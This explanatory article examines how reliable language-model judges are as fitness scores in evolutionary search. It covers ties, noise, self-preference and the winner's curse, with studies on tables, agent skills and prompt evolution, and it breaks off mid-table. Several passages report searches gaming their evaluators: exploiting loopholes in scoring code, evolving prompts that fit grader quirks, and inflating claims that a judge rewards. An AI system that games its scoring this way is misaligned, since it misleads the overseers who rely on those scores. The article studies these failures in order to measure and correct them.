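# How reliable are AI judges as fitness functions in evolutionary search?

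## How a language model comes to grade its own evolutionary search

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that look for good solutions by imitating natural selection. A program keeps a set of possible solutions, scores each one, discards the weak, makes altered copies of the strong, and repeats. Computer scientists have worked this way since the 1960s, and for most of that time the program made its changes at random, for example by flipping a digit or swapping two fragments of code. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can instead rewrite a solution with some understanding of what it is for. The same model can also score solutions, and many searches now use it for both jobs. How far the winning solution can be trusted then depends on how well the model's scores track real quality.

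### The loop

A candidate is one item in the search, which can be a text, a prompt, a program, or the design of an agent (an AI system that acts through tools). The proposer is the language model that writes new candidates by varying earlier ones. The fitness signal is the score that determines which candidates the search keeps.

In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) ran a small version of the loop on Contexto, an online game in which players guess a hidden word and see each guess's rank in a vocabulary sorted by similarity to that word. The search starts from fifteen candidates, each a category with three guesses in it. The game ranks the guesses, and a candidate's fitness is the best rank among its new words. The five best candidates found so far become parents. A language model rewrites each parent and combines the top two into one child. The game then ranks the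 new guesses, and the cycle repeats until a guess reaches rank 1, for at most fifty generations.

The same steps work on prose if something can score it. For example, an online shop might want a description of an insulated steel bottle. A language model writes four versions. A judge, a language model prompted to score or compare candidates, rates each from 1 to 10, and the search keeps the two with the highest ratings.

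| Candidate | What it does | Score | After generation 1 | After generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lists size, weight and steel grade | 5 | dropped | |
| B | Opens with tea that stays hot for twelve hours | 7 | kept | kept |
| C | Jokes about cold coffee | 4 | dropped | |
| D | Describes a hike at dawn | 6 | kept | dropped |
| E | Puts B's hot tea into D's hike | 8 | | kept |
| F | Cuts B to half its length | 7 | | dropped |

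After the first round, the proposer receives B and D with their scores and writes two new versions. E combines both parents, and F alters only one of them. The judge scores E and F, and the search ranks them alongside B and D. E ranks first, and B and F tie for second, so the search needs a tie-breaking rule. Here the rule is to keep the older candidate, so B stays. If the shop stops now, it publishes E; otherwise, E and B become the parents of generation three.

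### Scores from running the code

In some fields, code can score candidates exactly, without anyone's opinion. AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves computer programs, runs each program and measures the result. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It divides the system into a generator, which is a language model that mutates the better programs, and an evaluator, which is a "deterministic piece of code" that the user normally supplies. In one example, the goal is to find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible and no closed loops of three or four links. The evaluator runs the candidate program, counts the links in the network it produces and subtracts a penalty for every forbidden loop, so the same network always gets the same score.

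On hard problems, they evolved programs that search for a construction rather than programs that write one down. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and is scored on the best construction it finds. One slow call to the language model can then lead to millions of fast, exact checks.

Searches of this kind have a good record. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the post that launched the system, reported a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed gains well outside mathematics. On one power-grid problem, the search raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. It also made a logistics company's routes 10.4% more efficient than its earlier optimized ones. Each of these tasks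 had a result that could be measured. The launch post likewise limited the method to problems whose solution is an algorithm that a computer can check automatically.

### Scores from a reader

A search can't score a bottle description, an essay or a research idea by running it. The older solution was interactive evolution, in which people supply the scores. In the program that Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), a user looked at a screen of branching stick figures and picked the one to breed from. Later researchers applied the idea to matters of taste such as color schemes and the flavor of coffee. Interactive evolution works, but people are slow, cost money and get tired, so it is limited to tiny populations and few generations.

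Language models removed that limit. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes an early search in which language models both wrote and scored opinion pieces, short stories and poems. According to its introduction, any hope of automating such a search had until then rested on human evaluators. In each iteration, the loop picks a stored text and has a model write a variation. A model then assesses the variation's quality and its type (a romance or a horror story, a happy or a tragic ending), and the loop stores the variation if it beats the current best of that type. For quality, the prompt is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is a good story about a spy and a politician, and the score comes from how much more probable the model makes one answer than the other. A single run took 2,000 iterations, which is more stories than most people would read.

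*CytoCoScientist* (Huo, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated researcher for biology that evolves both algorithms and hypotheses. When it evolves an algorithm for cleaning up noisy data on gene activity in single cells, the score is the algorithm's measured error. When it evolves hypotheses, a language model compares them in a tournament, because an untested hypothesis has no direct measurement. A long experiment may well give an exact answer, but the search can't run one on every candidate, so it uses the language model's judgment instead.

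Agent behavior poses a related difficulty. *JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) evolves the programs that steer shopping agents. A benchmark can compute a reward from whether the agent bought the right item, but that reward may be unavailable when the agent works in a new setting. A person or a model then has to judge how well the agent did from a record of what it looked at and clicked.

### Marks, matches and rubrics

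The simplest way to use a judge is pointwise scoring, in which the judge sees one candidate and gives it an absolute score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which tells the model that it is an expert evaluator and asks it to assess a response for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, giving its reasoning first and then a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The bottle example used this method.

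In pairwise comparison the judge sees two candidates and picks the better. That yields a winner and no score, so the search has to turn many verdicts into a ranking, and *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) names votes and tournaments as the usual means. Several systems borrow the Elo rating from chess. If candidates *a* and *b* have ratings *R_a* and *R_b*, the formula expects *a* to win with probability

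*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R_b* − *R_a*)/400)),

and after the match *a*'s rating changes by *K*(*w* − *p*), where *w* is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of the step. Two candidates that both start at 1200 have *p* = ½, so with *K* = 32 the winner moves to 1216 and the loser to 1184. A win over a much higher-rated rival moves the rating further. In the system of Huo and colleagues, every hypothesis meets every other under the same research question and evidence. The search then chooses parents by weighing a hypothesis's rating against how often it has already served as one, so that neglected ideas get a turn.

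The number of pairwise comparisons grows much faster than the number of candidates. Four candidates make six pairs and twenty make 190, whereas pointwise scoring needs one call per candidate. An Elo rating also measures a hypothesis only against the others in its pool, so the top-rated hypothesis can still be poor.

Either method can use a rubric, a written set of criteria for the judge to apply. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives helpfulness, factual accuracy, relevance and clarity as examples. For the bottle, a rubric might ask whether the text states the capacity, says how long a drink stays hot and stays under sixty words. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues point out that a judge choosing from a list of described score levels is effectively answering a multiple-choice question. They attribute the growing interest in rubrics to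 the use of rubrics in training models where verification is difficult. A rubric narrows what the judge has to decide, but someone still has to choose the criteria and can choose the wrong ones.

### How close the grader is to the author

A fitness signal is self-generated when the proposer's own model, or one closely related to it, produces the score. There are degrees of this.

A model grades itself most directly when it assesses its work in the same reply that proposes it. In the Contexto search of Pan and colleagues, the model proposes words and states the probability that they will reach the top 100, along with a reason. With *fever* as the hidden word, one reply gave a probability of 0.8, and the best of its words ranked 5,053rd. The game's exact ranks decided which candidates survived, so this self-assessment did not harm the search, but a search for a good essay has no such ranks.

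A second arrangement keeps the same model but changes the prompt, so that the judge sees the finished candidate without the conversation that produced it. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) does this deliberately. Its judge is the same model as the "scientist" that does the system's general work, with a separate prompt that describes it as an impartial judge and instructs it to disregard length and answer yes or no. One of the comparison conditions in *JET* comes close to this. The proposer reads a record of what each candidate program did, with all rewards removed, and scores each candidate, and the one with the highest score wins. Starting fresh removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but not the model's preferences or the gaps in its knowledge.

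In other systems, the judge comes from the same company as the model that writes the candidates. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which separate agents generate research hypotheses, criticize them, rank them by Elo tournament and evolve the better ones. All of these agents run on Google's Gemini models. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search guided entirely by a judge's scores, in which a small OpenAI model writes the candidates and a stronger OpenAI model scores them.

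Nothing technical requires the same model to write the variations and judge them. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) evolved prompts with OpenEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the variations, and the configuration specified the judge separately. A user of such a tool can choose another developer's model as the judge. It is unclear how independent that judge would be, since developers train their models on much of the same public text.

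The last arrangement fits the judge to outside information. Teng and colleagues start with records of agents shopping for clothes, for which the true rewards are known. A model repeatedly rewrites the judge's program, including its prompts and the way it adjusts scores, to reduce the average gap between the judge's scores and the true rewards. The researchers choose the final version using a separate set of records. They then freeze the judge and use it to guide a search on other kinds of shopping, where the search has no access to the true rewards. They compare it with an unfitted judge that follows a fixed rubric. A fitted judge could still run on the same model as the proposer, but known outcomes have had a chance to correct it.

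### What the score is supposed to stand for

True quality is what the search is meant to improve, as an exact test, human raters or real outcomes would measure it. The in-loop score is the score a candidate received during the search, which the search used to select it. For the shop, true quality might be the share of visitors who buy the bottle. Candidate E has an in-loop score of 8, but no visitor has seen it yet. Suppose the shop later shows B and E to large, equal groups of visitors, and 31 in a thousand buy the bottle after seeing B, compared with 29 in a thousand after seeing E. The search then promoted the worse text, even though every step of the loop worked as designed.

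If *q*(*c*) is the true quality of a candidate *c* on the judge's ten-point scale and *e*(*c*) is the judge's error, the in-loop score is *s*(*c*) = *q*(*c*) + *e*(*c*). Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so *s*(*a*) must exceed *s*(*b*) whenever *q*(*a*) exceeds *q*(*b*). A judge that overrates every candidate by two points picks the same winners as a perfect judge, but one that is off by a quarter of a point on average can still pick the wrong winner if its errors differ between the two best candidates. Teng and colleagues make the same point about their shopping agents, for which a low average error matters less than ranking two programs correctly when one is about to replace the other.

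The distinction also applies, to some extent, to exact evaluators. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a report by mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, warns that the system optimizes whatever the scoring code measures, which in their case was performance on a finite list of test cases. Georgiev and colleagues found that some searches exploited loopholes, for instance where the code checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months uncovering the unstated constraints that a scoring function had to contain before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. A person can read scoring code and fix such gaps, but a judge's errors lie in the weights of a neural network, and the usual way to find them is to compare its scores with a more reliable measure.

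Those errors can spoil a search in five ways. With poor resolution, the judge cannot distinguish close candidates, so the tie between B and F may hide a real difference, and E's one-point lead over B may be noise. The winner's curse is the upward bias in the score of a candidate chosen because it scored highest, so part of E's 8 is probably luck. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score text from its own model higher than equally good text from elsewhere, which would put a human copywriter's version at a disadvantage. Exploitation is a rise in score caused by the judge's errors, without a matching rise in true quality, as when later generations include a promise that the tea stays hot for three days and the judge scores them higher for it. Drift is a change in the true quality that a given score corresponds to as the search proceeds, so a text that scores 8 in generation fifty may be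 worse than one that scored 8 in generation two.

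## Whether a judge can tell close candidates apart

The candidates in an evolutionary search soon become similar. In the bottle example, candidate F was B cut to half its length, and after thirty generations most of the surviving descriptions would probably share an opening and a selling point. The judge then has to rank texts that differ by a clause or two. Resolution is the smallest true difference in quality between candidates that an evaluation can reliably detect. When parents and offspring differ by less than that, the search keeps candidates more or less at random.

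Developers usually validate a judge on an easier problem than telling close candidates apart. They collect outputs of widely varying quality on many topics, ask people to rate them, and report how well those ratings correlate with the judge's scores. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means a perfect increasing linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. A judge can do well on that test and still be useless for choosing among three versions of one text.

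### High agreement, random choices

Suppose the shop orders three descriptions for each of three products. People rate them out of ten, and so does a judge.

| Product | True quality of versions 1, 2 and 3 | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steel bottle | 7, 8, 9 | 8, 7, 8 |
| Camping stove | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 5 |
| Printer cable | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 3 |

Over all nine texts the correlation is 0.92, because the bottle descriptions are good, the cable descriptions are dull, and the judge scores them accordingly. Within each product the correlation is exactly zero. For the bottle and the cable, the judge gives its top score to both the best version and the worst, so the shop has to choose between them at random. For the stove, the top score goes to the middle version. On average the shop gets the same quality as it would by picking versions at random.

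Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on real data. The setting was best-of-*n* selection, in which a judge picks one of several answers to the same prompt. That amounts to one generation of a search, with no offspring. The analysis splits the score of answer *i* to prompt *x* into two parts:

*s*(*x*, *i*) = *m*(*x*) + *d*(*x*, *i*)

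Here *m*(*x*) is the average score of all answers to that prompt, and *d*(*x*, *i*) is how far the score of answer *i* is above or below that average. A correlation over the whole dataset reflects both parts, but the choice among answers to one prompt depends only on *d*.

The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four answers of roughly similar standard to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and reference scores stored with the data stood in for true quality. The correlation was 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts. Landesberg then asked how much of the possible benefit the judge delivered:

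recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

Recovery was 21.0%. The judge found the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for guessing. Much of the loss came from ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score.

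The same data also show how a validation test can overstate a judge's ability. When Landesberg added one deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though the judge was no better at separating the four good ones.

Some judges do much better than this. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 to 69.4% for GPT-5.2, and all five judges had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. A small pilot in which one model wrote all four answers was the closest to an evolutionary search. Recovery was 2.2%, with an overall correlation of 0.70. The pilot had only 24 prompts and used another language model's scores as the reference, so the exact figure means little, but the low recovery fits the expectation that answers from a single source are harder to tell apart.

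### Eight versions of the same table

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, used a judge in a loop of repeated revision. The task was to turn a picture of a table into HTML with the right text in the right cells. A metric called TEDS measures the result exactly. It treats the candidate and a reference version as trees of rows and cells, counts the edits needed to make them match, and converts the count into a similarity from 0 to 1.

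The same small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, wrote the tables and judged them. In each round, the judge saw the picture and the latest HTML, listed up to five errors and gave a score from 0 to 100. The model then used the list to revise its table. This produced eight candidates, including the first attempt, for each of 476 tables from company reports and 272 tables from a mixed collection of papers, textbooks and newspapers. The software blocked access to the reference files while the loop ran, so the judge never saw the reference, and Kim computed TEDS only afterwards. Each revision became the starting point for the next, whatever its score, so the experiment tests which of the eight candidates the judge would have picked at the end.

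The judge's scores separated the candidates poorly. When two candidates' HTML differed, the judge still gave them the same score 49.1% of the time for the company tables and 37.5% for the mixed ones. Even when their TEDS scores differed by at least 0.05, it tied them 42.2% of the time for the company tables and 23.6% for the mixed ones. About four fifths of all the judge's scores were 95 or higher.

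The scores were also unstable. Kim had the judge score the candidates for 39 tables three times, at the setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of candidates. The set of top-scoring candidates stayed the same for only 41% of tables, so a search that reran the judge would often have kept a different winner.

Ties were so common that the outcome depended heavily on the tie-breaking rule. The table gives the average change in TEDS relative to the first attempt.

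| Rule for choosing among the eight candidates | Company tables | Mixed tables |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first attempt | 0 | 0 |
| Highest judge score, earliest on ties | −0.0062 | +0.0072 |
| Highest judge score, latest on ties | −0.0179 | +0.0052 |
| Highest judge score, random on ties | −0.0138 | +0.0056 |
| Winner of a pairwise tournament | −0.0191 | +0.0060 |
| Random candidate | −0.0143 | +0.0026 |
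| Last candidate | −0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Best candidate by TEDS | +0.0186 | +0.0260 |

On the company tables, always keeping the first attempt beat every way of using the judge's scores. The rule that prefers the earliest candidate beat a random pick on both collections, but quality on the company tables fell from round to round, so any rule that favours early candidates will look good there. Kim compared the rule's result with a simulation in which the scores carried no information, and could not tell the two apart on the company tables.

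The bottom row shows that better candidates were available. The model had often produced a table closer to the reference than its first attempt, but choosing by the judge's scores captured none of that gain on the company tables and at most 28% on the mixed ones. Kim also tried accepting a revision only if its score exceeded the current table's score by at least 20 points. This rule captured 44.5% of the gain on the mixed tables, though Kim chose the 20-point margin after seeing the results. On the company tables, the rule changed only 12 of 476 outputs, and the results were still slightly worse than the first attempts.

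The judge's error lists don't appear to have caused the decline. When Kim reran the loop on 99 company tables without them, leaving only a general request to improve the table, the average loss was 0.0122, the same as with the lists. A further experiment suggests that the request itself was responsible. When Kim told the model to keep the existing structure unless the picture clearly called for a change, the share of company tables that lost more than 0.10 fell from 3.6% to 0.8%, although the average quality still didn't rise. The damage therefore began with the proposer. A judge that could tell the versions apart well enough would have rejected the damaged ones, but this judge gave some of them a perfect 100.

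TEDS may be an unfair measure of the judge, because it rewards the dataset's layout conventions and the judge applied different ones. In a typical case, the judge flagged a section label placed in an ordinary cell, the model stretched the label into a full-width header, and the TEDS score fell. Readers might have preferred the new version, but Kim did not test this. Still, a search has the same problem whenever its judge's conventions differ from those of the people who will use the results.

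Kim also repeated the loop on 100 tables with five other models writing the HTML. Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts averaged a TEDS of only 0.57, and the loop raised that by about 0.09. The judge's picks beat random ones under all three tie-breaking rules. Haiku's candidates also had the most room to improve of the six models. A coarse judge may therefore be good enough early in a search, when candidates are poor and differ a lot, but stop being useful as they converge.

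### A hundred skills and one attempt each

Agents add another source of noise because, unlike an HTML table, an agent can vary between runs, succeeding once and failing once on the same instructions. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Resolution Hypothesis* that this noise is the main obstacle to evolving agents. In their view, proposers write better candidates, but the searches fail because they can't identify which candidates are better.

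The first half of that claim needs evidence that better candidates exist. The researchers had a model write 100 skills, short documents of advice that an agent reads before a task. An agent then attempted ten tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of computing jobs with automatic tests, sixteen times with each skill. The agent succeeded in 49.2% of attempts with a randomly chosen skill and 61.8% with the best skill for each task. Most of that difference is luck, because the best of 100 noisy results would beat the average even if all the skills were equally good. In a simulation with equal skills, the best result for each task averaged 58.4%, so real differences between skills account for about 3.4 points, a modest but worthwhile gain.

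To test selection methods, Zeng and colleagues used a second pool of 100 skills on eleven Terminal-Bench tasks. They gave each method one attempt per skill and estimated the skill's true quality from its remaining attempts, of which there were at least seven. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also carried out the tasks. It read the full record of each attempt except the test result. The table shows how often each method chose the better of two skills, with 95% intervals.

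| Method of choosing | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50.0% |
| Test result of one attempt | 49.7% ± 1.9 |
| Judge scores each attempt | 45.4% ± 4.5 |
| Judge compares two attempts | 49.0% ± 2.2 |
| Judge diagnoses errors, then estimates the chance of success | 46.9% ± 3.5 |

The exact tests did no better than a coin flip either, even though each one correctly reported whether the attempt had succeeded. One attempt is weak evidence of how good a skill is. The rank correlation between a single test result and a skill's true quality was 0.054. A judge that reads the same attempt is affected by the same luck and adds errors of its own. For candidates that stay fixed, such as essays or bottle descriptions, there is no luck of this kind, and only the judge's errors remain. These results come from a single judge model and a single benchmark.

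Repeated over many rounds, such choices produce apparent progress. Zeng and colleagues re-measured every intermediate candidate from 32 finished runs of two search methods, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, using eight attempts per task instead of one. Both methods select on test results. The scores recorded during the search had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points, but the re-measured changes were between −3.2 and +0.4 points. The next section explains why the score of a selected candidate comes out too high.

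The same noise affects comparisons between search methods. If one run of a method varies with standard deviation τ because each search ends with a different candidate, and with standard deviation σ because each evaluation is noisy, then detecting a true difference Δ between two methods takes roughly

*N* = 15.7 × (τ² + σ²) / Δ²

runs of each. (The factor 15.7 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level.) Across 171 results in nine papers, the proposed method led its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, where the combined standard deviation is about 4.1 points, confirming such a lead takes 23 runs per method. Zeng and colleagues found that almost all the published results rested on one run or did not state the number. A comparison with one run per method would identify the best of four methods on Terminal-Bench 33% of the time, against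 25% by guessing.

Some published gains are far larger, between 10 and 40 points, which seems to contradict the hypothesis. Zeng and colleagues therefore audited the largest gains on twelve benchmarks, using candidates released with the original papers and others they evolved themselves. For each benchmark, they looked for the one-sentence instruction most likely to explain the gain and added only that instruction to the unevolved prompt. Across the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, the instruction recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

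Most of these sentences suited a quirk of the scoring code. For example, the released grader for a set of spreadsheet tasks treated every cell containing a formula as empty. Telling the agent to write plain values raised one model from 33.5% to 62.5%, while a full evolutionary search had reached 64.6%. After the researchers repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A few gains remained, such as 5 to 8 points on a question-answering benchmark where the evolved prompts had improved the search for documents. The researchers chose each sentence after reading the evolved prompts, so the audit shows that one sentence was enough, but the prompts may contain other useful advice. The audit still fits the idea of resolution well, because a quirk that affects most tasks produces a jump that even a noisy evaluation detects, whereas small real improvements are lost in the noise.

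### Finer scales

Giving the judge more scores to choose from reduces ties only if the judge can make distinctions that the old scale did not let it express. Landesberg's judge already had 101 scores and used about 20 of them. In a stricter prompt, Kim warned the judge that past scores had clustered too high and told it to use the full range. The judge then used 20 different scores instead of 12, but it still tied half of the differing pairs and gave more scores of 95 or above than before.

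Other models spread their scores more. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, used 47 different scores and tied only 6.4% of the differing pairs in a subset of the company tables. But its scores had a slightly negative correlation with TEDS, so it separated the tables without ranking them correctly. *GenArena* (2026), a study of image editing, reports both faults in one judge. On a scale from 0 to 10, Qwen3-VL 8B tied 23.5% of pairs for which people had a known preference and gave the worse image the higher score in 18.2%, an error that a finer scale could not fix even if it removed the ties.

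Stretching or recalibrating the scores afterwards can't help either if it leaves their order unchanged.

Researchers can measure more about an agent than whether it succeeds. Zeng and colleagues counted how many of an agent's checking commands, such as running a test, let it see that something had gone wrong. This measure had a noise variance 13 to 57 times smaller than the pass-or-fail result did. But an agent can check its work diligently and still fail the task, so they recommend the measure for diagnosis and warn against using it for selection.

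### Repeated scoring

Averaging several scores reduces random error in a predictable way. Suppose two candidates truly differ by Δ, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The chance that the better candidate gets the higher score is then

*P* = Φ(Δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average of *n* scores has an error of σ/√*n*. With an error of 4 points, close to what Zeng and colleagues measured on Terminal-Bench, and a true difference of 2 points, a single evaluation picks the better candidate 64% of the time. The average of sixteen picks it 92% of the time.

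In 16 runs of a real search with SkillOpt-Lite, averaging sixteen attempts per task at each selection step gave an average final test score of 64.4%, compared with 61.4% for the usual single attempt. The best final candidate scored 72.7%, up from 64.8%. With single attempts, an ordinary candidate would sometimes get a lucky score of, say, 80%. Later candidates could not beat that score, and the search stalled within four rounds. Averaging removed most of these lucky scores but required sixteen times as many evaluation attempts.

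Averaging repeated scores from one judge removes only some of its error, because part of the error is the same every time. A judge that wrongly marks down a table layout will probably do so in all sixteen readings. Landesberg averaged five scores per answer on 500 prompts. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Repeating the scoring only for the top two answers, and only when they were close, gave 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20. In a test on 300 prompts, asking the judge to reason step by step before scoring made it less accurate.

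### Direct comparison

Pairwise comparison gave the largest improvement in any of these studies, and also some of the clearest failures. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers in two ways, first by scoring each answer separately and then by comparing the two directly, with a tie allowed. Ties fell from 59.8% of pairs to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, although both recovery figures are somewhat higher because 500 of the pairs contained an obviously bad answer. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 had scored the answers equally although the reference preferred one. When it compared these answers directly, it almost always chose one and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could evidently tell many of them apart despite giving them equal scores. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like chatbot answers sound in 47 languages, also found that comparison raised agreement with human preferences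 by up to 18 percentage points over separate scoring.

The advantage did not extend to choosing among four answers. When Landesberg had GPT-4.1-mini compare every pair of answers, recovery was 12.3%, against 26.2% for plain scoring. With GPT-5 it was 68.6% against 79.8%, and the comparisons used about twice as many tokens. These audits covered only 100 and 40 prompts, respectively. Scoring by GPT-5 had recovered 21% on the full 5,000, so the absolute percentages from these small samples are not very reliable.

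In Kim's experiment, the judge did no better than chance when it had to pick the better of two candidates. Among pairs that really differed, its choice agreed with TEDS in 48.4% of cases on the company tables and 49.1% on the mixed ones. It also changed its answer on about a quarter of such pairs from the company tables when the two candidates swapped places. The judge seems to have given tied scores here because it could not tell which candidate was better.

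Forcing a choice can also make a weak or irrelevant preference decisive. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models gave pairs of answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, yet still picked winners, and often picked a different winner when asked the same question again. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports that judges of recorded speech favored louder clips much more consistently when comparing clips than when scoring them separately. One judge barely changed its score when the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a clip, but it chose the padded clip in only 7% of direct comparisons, so a search that relied on those comparisons would favor clips with less silence.

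Allowing ties avoids some of this but again loses resolution. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared passages that differed in how well they answered a search query. The models declared a tie in roughly 24% to 45% of cases, more often as the passages got closer in quality, and seldom preferred the worse passage. Their stated confidence was about the same when they were wrong as when they were right, so a search could not use it to decide which verdicts to trust.

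Comparison may not help in a given search, so it is worth testing beforehand. A developer can take parents and offspring from a trial run, have the judge compare each pair in both orders, and check the verdicts against human ratings or an exact test. The pairs have to be as similar as those the search will produce, because obviously bad candidates would inflate the judge's measured accuracy. Landesberg estimates that a judge choosing among four answers needs a correlation of about 0.4 with true quality within each task to achieve half of the available gain, and about 0.76 to achieve three quarters.

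## Why the winning score is too high, and what held-out items correct

Candidate E's score of 8 is probably too high, because the search picked E for its score. Suppose four descriptions all deserve a 6, and the judge's error on each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each score is right on average, but the search keeps the highest, which is a 7 unless all four errors are negative. That happens one time in sixteen, so the winning score averages 6.875. With two candidates it would average 6.5. The overstatement grows as the search tries more candidates.

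A score is true quality plus error, so a candidate can rank first through high quality or a lucky error, and most winners have some of each. This is called the winner's curse. The term comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

Exact tests have the same problem if they use a limited number of tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined SWE-bench Verified, a public ranking of 173 AI systems on 500 programming tasks. They estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 points of the leaders' 79.2%. In 2025 the top score rose 13 times, seven of those times by less than 0.9 points.

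### The size of the overstatement

Suppose the shop now evolves a prompt that writes descriptions for its whole catalogue, instead of a description of one bottle. Each candidate prompt's in-loop score is its average over the products in the selection set. A mediocre prompt can score well because those products happen to suit it. Scoring it on held-out items, here products that the search never used for selection or feedback, would reveal this.

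Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapted standard statistics to this situation. For the best-scoring candidate of a generation,

expected overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × σ × κ.

*K* is the number of candidates, *s* is the standard deviation of their true quality, *n* is the number of items, and *v* is the variance of a candidate's error on a single item.

- σ = √(*s*² + *v*/*n*) is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores. It combines real differences with error, and averaging over more items shrinks the error.
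- *h*² = *s*² / (*s*² + *v*/*n*) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences.
- κ is the average height of the best of *K* draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations above the mean. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

On average, the winner scores σκ above its generation's mean. If quality and error both follow normal distributions, a share *h*² of that lead comes from higher quality and the rest from error. Animal and plant breeders have long used the same calculation. When a breeder keeps the tallest plants, their offspring are on average taller than the previous generation but shorter than their parents, because some of the parents' height came from good soil, which the offspring do not inherit.

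Four candidates might have a true spread of 2 percentage points and a per-item error variance of 0.05. At that variance, if items are marked right or wrong, two candidates get different results on roughly one item in ten.

| Items | Standard deviation of the error | *h*² | Winner's lead in the scores | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 | 0.11 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 0.34 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
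| 256 | 1.4 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

With 16 items, the winner appears to be 6.1 points better than the average candidate but is really 0.7 points better. With 256 items, the apparent lead is smaller, but most of it is real. An error-free evaluation would pick a candidate 2.1 points better than average. With 16 items, writing sixteen candidates instead of four adds about half a point to the real lead and almost four points to the overstatement.

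The formula describes the top candidate whether or not the search adopts it. Most searches adopt it only if it beats the incumbent, the candidate currently in use, which makes the overstatement worse when most new candidates are bad. Suppose a single candidate is 4 points worse than the incumbent and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 4 points. The candidate will win about 16% of the time, and in those cases its score will overstate the change by about 6 points on average. The search will then record an average gain of about 2 points when the true change is a loss of 4.

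### Searches checked against 600 held-out items

Hu and Tang tested this on language models that rewrite their own instructions. The models sorted questions into 50 types (TREC), sorted bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each search began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In every generation, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The version that scored best on the selection set replaced the current instruction if it scored higher, a rule called greedy selection. None of these choices used the 600 held-out items.

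Most rewrites made the instruction worse. The first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task. When the researchers picked winners on 16 items and measured them on other items, between 1% and 51% of a winner's apparent lead over its generation was real. The noise model predicted these shares with an average error of about 0.03 when it used the actual distribution of effects and 0.06 when it assumed a normal one.

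Hu and Tang pre-registered the main study, writing down its hypotheses before the first run. They tested four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of 20 generations for each. The table gives the results for greedy selection in percentage points. The gap is the final in-loop score minus accuracy on the held-out items.

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Gap, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Gap, 256 items |
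|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
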